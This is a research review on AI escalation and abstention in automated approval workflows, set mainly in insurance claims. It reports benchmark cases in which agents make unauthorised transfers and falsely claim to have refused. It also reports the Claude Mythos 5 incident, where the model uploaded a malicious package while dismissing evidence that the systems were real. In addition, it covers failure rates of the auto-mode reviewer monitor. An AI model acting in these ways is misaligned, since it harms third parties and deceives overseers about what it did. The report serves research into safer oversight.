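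Each trial had two turns. In the first, the language model read a case, such as an applicant with a credit score of 712 who wanted $12,000 to consolidate debts, and predicted the outcome. The prompt usually included a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with scores above 700. In the second turn, the language model saw its own prediction and had to implement it or escalate the case to a person.

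All the models escalated less as the accuracy in the hint rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse to this threshold, t. The threshold is justified if an error is 1/(1 − t) times as bad as an escalation.

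| Model | Implied threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

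A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even when the prediction is certain to be right. No penalty for errors could justify escalating that often, but the line is only a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

The lower thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because the basic prompt did not specify how bad an error would be and each model had to make its own assumption. These assumptions differ widely within a model family, which is a problem for an insurer. If the insurer's proper threshold is 75%, GPT-5-mini will tend to decide too many claims itself, and GPT-5-nano will tend to send too many to a person. Model size does not reliably predict how readily a model escalates either, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller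 GPT-5-nano.

The researchers then removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with one that was 85% accurate, they took its estimate to be 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But the average hid large errors. The model underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment.

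But the models did not state these estimates. A model might escalate more without a hint because it has no statistic to justify acting, and the method would record this as the model being less confident in its prediction. The thresholds are more trustworthy because they come directly from the models' choices.

### Getting the threshold right

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to get two models to escalate when the hint's accuracy was below 75% and act when it was above. This threshold is correct when an error is four times as bad as an escalation. They added a sentence stating that ratio, allowed more reasoning, or did both. Decisions that followed the threshold counted as correct, and random choices would be correct half the time.

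| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In the detailed results, cost wording alone had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B but produced an 11-point gain for GPT-5-mini, although the summary in the paper's introduction reports no effect. GPT-5-mini may have used the cost ratio because it still reasons a little at its lowest setting. More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model predicted outcomes better but also escalated less.

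Fine-tuning worked better than either prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint and then calculate whether to escalate under the cost rule. After training, the model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on all four main datasets, including the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

This success depended on the hint. Without it, the model still did the calculation but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score on the hotel and loan cases fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because when an error is weighted as 50 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 98% and any figure in that range leads to the same decision. When an error is weighted as only 4 times as bad, the figure does affect the decision, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of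 the time.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the cost rule, but not to judge its own accuracy. An insurer could supply an accuracy figure from records of how often the model had been right about similar claims, but a few lines of code could then apply the threshold without any fine-tuning.

### Tasks that an agent should not finish

Real tasks rarely come with a separate question about whether to go ahead. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was sound and the other was the same task with a single change that made it wrong to complete. The table lists the eight kinds of change, with examples from a claims department instead of the benchmark's own. The last column gives the models' average scores.

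| Problem | Example | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| *Detectable before the agent starts* | | |
| Missing detail | The request does not name the claimant | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out" a claim could mean pay it or close it | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Pay today, but only after next week's inspection | 33% |
| High stakes | The request would erase a whole year's claims | 36% |
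| Inadequate tools | The agent has no way to send a payment | 67% |
| *Detectable only during the work* | | |
| Tool failure | The system for checking identities is down | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different accident dates | 28% |
| Emerging risk | The payee's account turns out to have a fraud warning | 55% |

In scoring tasks that would change something, a program checked whether the agent had taken the critical action, such as sending the payment, and a model judge decided whether the agent's final reply declined the task. The action and the reply both had to be right. For tasks that only required a report, the score depended on the judge's verdict alone.

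An agent earned credit for a pair only if it completed the sound version and declined the flawed one. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, as it does with Youden's J. An agent that ignored the details and acted with probability a would get both versions right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but 59.1% of the flawed ones. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the flawed tasks (79.0% against 76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop, from 91.7% on sound tasks to 43.6% on flawed ones.

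Part of this gap comes from the 17.8% of runs on flawed tasks in which the agent did not take the critical action but also did not tell the user it had declined. Counting those runs as restraint would raise the success rate to about 78%, close to the rate on sound tasks. Liu and colleagues have good reason to count them as failures, because a claims handler who hears nothing may assume the payment went out. But an insurer could fix silent stopping with a status check, which would not help if the agent had already sent the money.

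In another 19.7% of runs, the agent neither held back nor declined, and in 2.6% it took the action and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten flawed tasks that required an action. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account had too little money.

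Failing to notice the problem explains only some of this. In 74% of failures on problems that appeared during the work, the agent had already received the relevant evidence from a tool. The agents also weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake, although under the cost rule an agent should need more confidence before taking an action it cannot undo. The judge found a refusal in 63% of replies to flawed tasks that would have changed something and in 62% of replies to flawed tasks that required only a report.

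### Asking for help partway through

Asking is better than stopping when one answer from a colleague would let the work continue. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied a missing piece if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

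Most of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. If it had asked all its questions before starting, it would have missed most of what it needed to know.

The table gives the results for database tasks. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

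| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, the success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The drops are this large partly because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 13% of the time. The last two columns are therefore a better measure of how well the models ask. The GPT models missed most of the gaps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of them by asking many questions, including many irrelevant ones.

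To penalise both faults, Trinh and colleagues combine the two columns in a score:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. If an agent asked 50 questions and asked about 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions were relevant, it would score 14.5%.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes submitted its work after recognising in its reasoning that it was stuck. A model that classified the failures found this in 45% of those involving a mismatch with what the user wanted. Better detection would not fix this, because in terms of the three steps in a decision, Opus's estimate was sound but its action did not follow from it.

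Models can be at least partly trained to ask good questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps in the instructions that its questions covered. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks and vice versa. However, the evaluation used only 30 held-out tasks of each kind. All of them had incomplete instructions, so it did not test whether training made the model ask needless questions when instructions were complete.

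### When to ask

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information and that the agent cannot undo. If an agent has written a report using calendar quarters and then learns that the client meant fiscal quarters, most of the report may be useless.

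They measured this by giving agents the missing information at set points in 84 incomplete tasks, whether or not the agents had asked. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that use software tools.

| When the answer arrived | Goal was unclear | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
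| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An explanation of the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task, while information about which data to use lost value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but their results do not support this as a general rule. On programming tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Where late information did lower success below the rate for agents that never received it, the drops were small for samples of 18 and 28 combinations of task and model.

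In 300 further sessions on incomplete office tasks, agents could ask questions but did not have to. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues label GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task was missing something, though some of the gaps were harmless and an ideal agent would not have asked every time. Asking more often did not go with more success, as Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%.

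Timing matters in the same way when an agent hands over the whole task. Shaikh adds the cost of the remaining work, r, to the threshold for passing a case to a fallible reviewer:

escalate when p < q − c_l / c_w + r / c_w

The insurer's reviews cost $5, its errors cost $20, and its reviewer is right 90% of the time. If finishing the claim would cost the agent another $2 of computing (r = $2), it should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Once the work is done, r is zero and the threshold returns to 65%. An agent should therefore be more willing to hand over a doubtful claim when it has a lot of work left.

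But this formula compares only handing over now with finishing alone, and it may be better to read one more document before deciding. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent using the formula handed over 62% of its cases after the first piece of evidence. A rule that allowed for the value of waiting handed over 40% in total, cost less and led to more correct answers (96.0% against 93.4%).

Shaikh also tested early handovers on 257 programming problems, using a simpler rule with a fixed threshold. A small model solved 62% of them alone. When it could pass a problem to a larger model partway through, the pair solved 75%. Together they also generated slightly fewer words than the small model had alone, because the small model abandoned answers that were going badly. Letting it finish before deciding took about 40% more text for the same result. These figures treat both models' text as equally expensive,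 so they overstate the money saved. Handing over early also meant relying on weaker evidence, since the small model's signals of doubt barely separated successes from failures at the start (0.51, where 0.5 is chance) but did so moderately well by the end (0.76).

Outside benchmarks, agents do stop to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Unlike the benchmarks, these figures don't measure how often Claude Code should have asked but did not.

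### Explaining away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while maintaining that its environment was simulated.

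There was plenty of evidence against this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The context of the task had therefore distorted the model's estimate of whether the systems were real.

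The model's actions also didn't follow its estimate of whether the target was real. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to settle on the upload, and added signs that the target was real. With those signs, the model noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without them, but it went on to act outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. In another replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5% and carried on. Under the cost rule, if attacking a real system is more than 20 times as bad as pausing to check, a 5% chance is enough reason to stop.

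The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route when it was told directly that the host was on the public internet. These were unusual tests, in which the model had orders to attack something and ran without its normal safeguards, but an instruction to escalate at the start of a long claim could become less effective in the same way.

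Agents also need a way to stop. In one of the other incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Why the results differ

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time on the moral dilemmas, and half of the eight models had thresholds above 90% on the other tasks. But agents with a tool for asking questions missed most of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' programming tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash never used such a tool in Gulati and colleagues' sessions. A likely explanation is that the models in the first study had to answer a separate question about escalation, whereas the agents had to think of that question themselves while working on a task.

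Two other results fit this explanation. Aggarwal's models stopped making most of their unjustified market forecasts once they had to classify the question as knowable or not before acting. The reminder in Anthropic's replays worked best when it came immediately before the next action. Both the classification and the reminder made deciding whether to proceed a separate step.

Giving models the option not to commit is not enough to make them use it often. They seldom flipped the coin in the kidney study and declined only 1% of questions in the clinical registry. Both studies offered declining as one possible response to the main question and didn't ask about it separately. Asking separately doesn't make every model cautious either, since GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B had low thresholds.

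Other differences between the studies could explain the contrast even if the question had no effect. The studies used different models, and an agent that stops midway leaves its task unfinished, which isn't a concern when a model escalates a single prediction. If training rewards agents for completing tasks, they may have learned to avoid stopping early.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same agents on Liu and colleagues' pairs of tasks twice, the second time with a program that intercepts each critical action and prompts the agent to choose between acting and escalating. If the agents declined more of the flawed tasks in the second run but still completed the sound ones, the prompt would be helping them use information they already had. If they declined more of both, it would only be making them more cautious, and the insurer would pay for the extra reviews.

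## What happens to borderline requests in automated approval?

What happens to a borderline request depends on the approval system as well as the model. The model's doubt is useful only if the system can act on it. If the system accepts only "approve" or "deny", an undecided model has to pick one. If the system treats a missing verdict as a denial, the claimant is turned down even though nobody has decided against them.

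### One refund request, step by step

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on an invented borderline request, using a paraphrase of Airbnb's policy. A guest rents an apartment through Airbnb for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports this on the first day, with a video, and stays. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy covers an advertised amenity that does not work but excludes minor inconveniences, and the limited hot water could count as either.

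The table follows the request through a simple approval workflow. Yao and colleagues tested only the model's verdict, and the other steps are illustrative.

| Step | What should happen | How doubt can enter | Default that produces a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A program checks that the guest complained within 72 hours | The date is missing | An empty field counts as a missed deadline |
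| Evidence | The system collects the video, the host's reply and similar past cases | The file lacks the original listing | The request lapses if the guest does not send it |
| Model verdict | The model decides whether the problem is a minor inconvenience | Both readings are plausible | Any reply other than "approve" counts as "deny" |
| Human review | A person rules on what the policy means | The reviewer is unsure, or the queue is long | The request expires before anyone rules on it |
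| Action | The system pays the guest or sends a refusal | The payment fails | Nobody tries again |

The guest gets no money in any of these five cases, but only the verdict and the human review address what the policy means. A company that records all five as denials cannot tell how many requests were judged not to qualify under the policy.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates how American health insurers review requests for treatment. An agent takes in the request, checks the patient's plan, passes the case through nurse and physician reviews, and issues a decision. It may also have to request information or discuss the case with the treating doctor. A case can have any of 29 statuses, and the agent cannot undo a handoff. If the agent defaults early, it could therefore end a case before anyone with the authority to interpret the policy has read it.

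### How past decisions tip the balance

A company may show the model similar past cases alongside the written policy, hoping to make its decisions more consistent. Yao and colleagues tested how this affects borderline requests. With help from an AI assistant, they wrote 310 requests under nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some but not all of four trials. Three people who had not written the requests judged 40 of them, and found that 35 could not be decided directly from the policy.

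For each request, the researchers wrote near-copies to serve as past cases. Three clearly deserved denial. In the hot-water example, these were a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, guests who had left the tap running for an hour, and a complaint made three weeks after checkout. Three others clearly deserved approval, such as a winter stay with no hot water. The researchers could then change a past case's recorded outcome without changing its facts. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without past cases, it approved them 51.5% of the time.

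| Past cases shown | Recorded as "deny" | No outcome recorded | Recorded as "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Deserved denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing only the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. Approvals rose under all nine policies.

Recorded denials affected the approval rate more than recorded approvals did. Adding "deny" to past cases that had no outcome lowered the rate by 28 points in the first row and 26 in the second, while adding "approve" raised it by only 5 and 18. If a company's records are mostly denials, the model could therefore deny more of its borderline requests.

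Following the recorded outcomes is sometimes reasonable. If Airbnb really had refunded a guest for a crooked shower head, it would be fair to refund someone who kept running out of hot water. But records can be wrong, and the prompt told the model to apply the written criteria. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong, and that it should decide by the criteria, reduced the effect from 39 points to 22. Simply telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.

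Past cases still influence the decision when their outcomes are removed, but in the opposite direction. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in all six trials when it saw the trivial complaints without outcomes, and in none when it saw the serious ones. Compared with a stay with no water at all, having only ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience.

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude and three GPT models. They also used a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. The table gives the change in approval rate in percentage points. The "outcomes" columns show the effect of changing the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve". The "facts" columns show the effect of replacing past cases that deserved denial with ones that deserved approval, with no outcomes recorded.

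| Model | Outcomes, original set | Outcomes, same criterion | Facts, original set | Facts, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
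| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Haiku and Luna, the smallest models in their families, followed the recorded outcomes most. The effect on Opus and Terra was too small to distinguish from zero, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in the same-criterion set. Although Opus's average effect was near zero, "approve" outcomes in the same-criterion set made it more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

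The facts changed the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models. The researchers had chosen requests that divided DeepSeek, so these may not have been close calls for the strongest models. Without past cases, Sol agreed with the human judges 94.9% of the time. But the facts still shifted Sol's decisions by 27 and 41 points, so the requests being clear-cut probably doesn't explain why outcomes hardly affected it.

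The models may have reasonably inferred that the new claim was weaker because it lacked something the strong past claims had, or the strong past claims may simply have led them to apply a stricter standard. Yao and colleagues could not tell which, but two of their results suggest that the shift does not improve decisions. The facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by about 25 points both on requests that the human judges approved and on those they denied. Sol also agreed with the judges less often whenever it was given past cases without outcomes.

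These past cases were near-copies of the request, which a real archive might not contain. When DeepSeek instead saw near-copies of a different request, chosen at random from those under the same policy, the effect of the outcomes fell to about 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A search tool would find closer matches than a random choice. When a keyword search picked the cases from a store with no near-copies of the request, reversing every stored outcome still moved DeepSeek's decisions by 15.6 points, compared with 24.9 points when the store included near-copies.

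Opus and Sol did not follow the reversed outcomes, but retrieving past cases still lowered their agreement with the human judges. When the retrieved cases carried the correct outcomes, agreement was 19.7 points lower for Opus and 15.4 points lower for Sol than with no past cases. A company using either model might get better decisions by leaving past cases out, though these figures are based on 39 requests.

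The models in this study could only approve or deny requests, so the study does not show whether any of them would have escalated. Forcing a choice also means that a model's general bias, such as the tendency to answer "no" that Huang measured, can affect its decisions on borderline requests.

An approval system can find borderline requests without asking the model by running each request several times and escalating it if the verdicts differ. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in three of six trials when it saw no past cases. If each trial has a 50% chance of approval, three trials will disagree 75% of the time. But in each of the four combinations of past cases that Yao and colleagues report for this request, all six trials gave the same verdict. Past cases can therefore hide that a request is borderline, as well as change its outcome. This is a single example, and the researchers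 may have picked it because it was striking.

### When a fixed rule can escalate

*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested whether models would escalate requests on their own when company policy required a person to approve them. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic profiles of new employees. For each profile, the model had to choose standard checks, enhanced checks or human approval. Policy required human approval for the 43 profiles that combined access to sensitive data with a managerial role or contractor status.

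The researchers tested two small, older models. Qwen2.5 escalated none of the 43 sensitive profiles to human approval and instead gave them all enhanced checks, which are one step below it. Llama 3.1 escalated all 43, along with 10 profiles that did not need it. Qwen2.5 was still right 74% of the time about whether a profile needed human approval, because 123 of the 166 profiles did not. An insurer that tracked only accuracy could miss that its system never escalates.

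The prompt did not include the policy, so the models had to infer the company's threshold. The result therefore shows how much the models' own thresholds differ, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found, but it is not evidence that either model would ignore a rule stated in the prompt.

Pacella and colleagues then added a fixed rule outside the model. With the three options ordered from least to most cautious, the system carries out

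final decision = max(model's choice, minimum that the policy requires)

With this rule in place, all 43 sensitive profiles went to a person. In one run, the rule raised Qwen2.5's choice on 143 of the 166 profiles, including 100 that it moved from standard to enhanced checks. The rule never lowers a choice, so it cannot correct excessive caution, and Llama 3.1 still sent 8 profiles to a person unnecessarily.

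Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that this decision needs no language model, because a program can make it from three fields in the profile. An insurer could use the same kind of rule to send every claim above $10,000 to a person. But such a rule works only where the policy is clear, so it would not help with the hot-water request, which is borderline because the policy does not settle it.

### Withholding approval without denying

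An approval system can also have a separate outcome for incomplete evidence. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) built one that checks doctors' bills against their notes. A program handles the fixed rules, such as how many times a doctor may bill for an item. A language model then reads the notes and judges whether they support the item, contradict it or lack a required detail. If a detail is missing, the model has to name it.

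The model must also back a judgment of "supported" or "contradicted" with an exact quotation from the notes. Otherwise, the system discards the judgment, records the reason and withholds approval. A bill therefore has four possible outcomes: supported, not supported, insufficiently documented, or impossible to evaluate.

The researchers tested four open models on 36 invented cases. Each model also handled every case in a single request, without the program or the quotation check. Across the four models, the full system approved 6 of the 108 bills it should not have approved, compared with 16 for the single request. Most of the improvement came from MedGemma, whose wrongful approvals fell from 14 to 5. However, the full system chose the correct outcome out of four slightly less often, in 111 of 144 cases compared with 118 for the single request.

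Of the 21 judgments the quotation check discarded, 19 had been correct. In one case, according to the notes, the doctor had not carried out an examination that appeared on the bill. Gemma, another of the models, correctly found the contradiction but did not quote the relevant sentence from the notes, so the case was classified as "impossible to evaluate" instead of "not supported". Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that the check tests whether the quoted text appears in the notes, but not whether it is relevant.

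Discarding 21 of roughly 630 judgments does little harm if a person then reviews those bills. But if an insurer treated "impossible to evaluate" as a denial, a doctor could lose payment for a valid item because the model failed to quote a sentence.

### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Anthropic's Claude Code is a widely deployed example. Until 2026, it normally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

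In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through without review, such as reading a file in the project. Everything else goes to a fast check, which answers only "yes" or "no" and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

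| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the fast check flags 850, and the second stage clears all but 40 of them. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic has also changed the reviewing model since then.

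In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but accepted a vague instruction from the user as permission. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the system might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. The system can therefore approve borderline requests too readily, even though its instructions are cautious.

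When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, an unattended run would stop at that point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without running the blocked action. If the reviewing model returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions.

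Denial is a reasonable default for an agent's borderline requests because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed after one retry. A guest or a claimant who is wrongly denied may have no alternative.

### What the queue costs

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day and a person needs four minutes to review one. The last column uses the $5 per review from the insurer's cost rule.

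| Escalation rate | Reviews a day | Staff hours a day | Eight-hour shifts | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 33 | 4 | $2,500 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 100 | 12.5 | $7,500 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 267 | 33 | $20,000 |

A change of model could move a company from one row to another, since even models from the same developer escalate at very different rates. If the company has staff to review 1,500 claims a day and a new model escalates 4,000, the backlog grows by 2,500 a day and reaches 22,500 after nine working days. A claim that joins the queue then will wait 15 working days, which is all the time the Kansas regulation allows an insurer to accept or deny it.

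The company could complete all 4,000 reviews in its 100 staff hours, but only by cutting each one from four minutes to 90 seconds.

### When reviewers stop reading

People who review many requests in a row may stop reading them carefully. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention, because most of those requests were probably harmless.

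The testers did worse as the session went on. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Neither fact explains the decline during the session.

A reviewer who approves everything is worse than no reviewer. Suppose the insurer's model estimates a 60% chance that a claim is valid and escalates it. If the model approved the claim itself, errors would cost $8 on average. If a reviewer approves it without reading it, errors still cost $8 on average, and the insurer also pays $5 for the review. Inattentive reviewers could also wrongly deny claims, for example if the file arrives with a recommendation to deny.

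### Who bears a default denial?

Denying by default can save a company money even when most of the affected claims are valid. Suppose 70% of the claims that a model leaves undecided are valid, and each is worth $400. The insurer denies them all, and one in ten of the wrongly denied claimants appeals. Each appeal costs the insurer $60 in extra work, after which it pays the claim. The handling cost per denied claim is

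0.7 × 0.1 × $60 = $4.20

This is less than the $5 for a review, and the insurer also keeps the money it owes to everyone who does not appeal. The average loss to claimants is

0.7 × 0.9 × $400 = $252

Even if the insurer ignored the money it kept, reviewing would be cheaper only if more than 12% of wrongly denied claimants appealed. The cost rule therefore protects claimants only if the cost of an error includes their losses as well as the insurer's.

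These numbers are invented. We cannot take real ones from the studies of past cases, onboarding and billing, because all three ended once a decision was made and have no data on appeals, waiting times or claimants who gave up.

A default denial is also hard to reconcile with the Kansas regulation, because the insurer has no policy provision to cite in the denial if the model returned no verdict. An insurer could instead pay any claim it has not decided by the deadline. That would shift the loss from claimants to the insurer and give the insurer a reason to keep the queue short.

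### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ mainly in what they cost and who pays.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason for each abstention | Some correct verdicts go to review | The company |
| A request for one named document | Delay and effort | The claimant |
| Separate thresholds for approving and denying | More reviews | The company |
| Audits of borderline cases | Time to write and judge test cases | The company |

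A stated reason lets the company send each undecided request to someone who can resolve it. Suppose 1,500 requests are escalated: 500 lack a document, 200 had a technical failure, and 800 depend on how the policy is interpreted. If the system asks claimants for the documents and retries the failures, reviewers at first have only the remaining 800 requests, which take 53 hours instead of the 100 needed for all 1,500. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard way to record such events that distinguishes an agent's decision to abstain from a timeout or a failure. CHAP is a company's draft specification and includes no evidence on whether the records improve decisions.

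Asking for a document takes little staff time, but it makes the claimant wait. Such requests work best if the model is given an exact list of what a complete file contains. In Hölter and colleagues' study, 14 billed items lacked a required detail. Four models recognised that a detail was missing in 44 of 56 judgments when they had a list of the required details, compared with 29 without the list. A request for "the invoice showing the installation date" is also easier to answer than one for "further documentation".

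The company must also decide what happens if the claimant does not reply. Shahid and colleagues' specification lets an agent ask a question with a deadline and a default. If 100 of the 500 claimants never answer, a reviewer would need under seven hours a day to handle their claims. Denying those claims would take no review time, but could mean rejecting as many as 100 valid ones. No document would help with the hot-water request, though, because both sides agree on the facts.

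Separate thresholds are expensive but can save more than they cost. With the insurer's earlier figures, in which a wrong approval costs $20 and a wrong denial $60, a person should review every claim whose chance of being valid is between 8% and 75%. An insurer that used 25% as its lower limit would deny the claims between 8% and 25% without a review. If there are 1,000 of these a day, spread evenly across that range, about 167 are valid, and denying them all costs $10,000. Reviewing them all costs $5,000 and takes 67 staff hours, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. The saving depends on the model's probabilities being accurate near the bottom of the scale, and none of the studies in this section tested such thresholds.

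An audit can show whether irrelevant details are deciding borderline cases. Yao and colleagues recommend that a company select requests on which its own model's decisions are split, write near-copies of them, change the outcomes and the facts separately, and then repeat the test with its own search tool. The test needs little computing, with 2,730 decisions for each Claude and GPT model, but writing the cases takes longer because the 65 requests needed 780 near-copies. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, because the effects differed so much between models in the same family.

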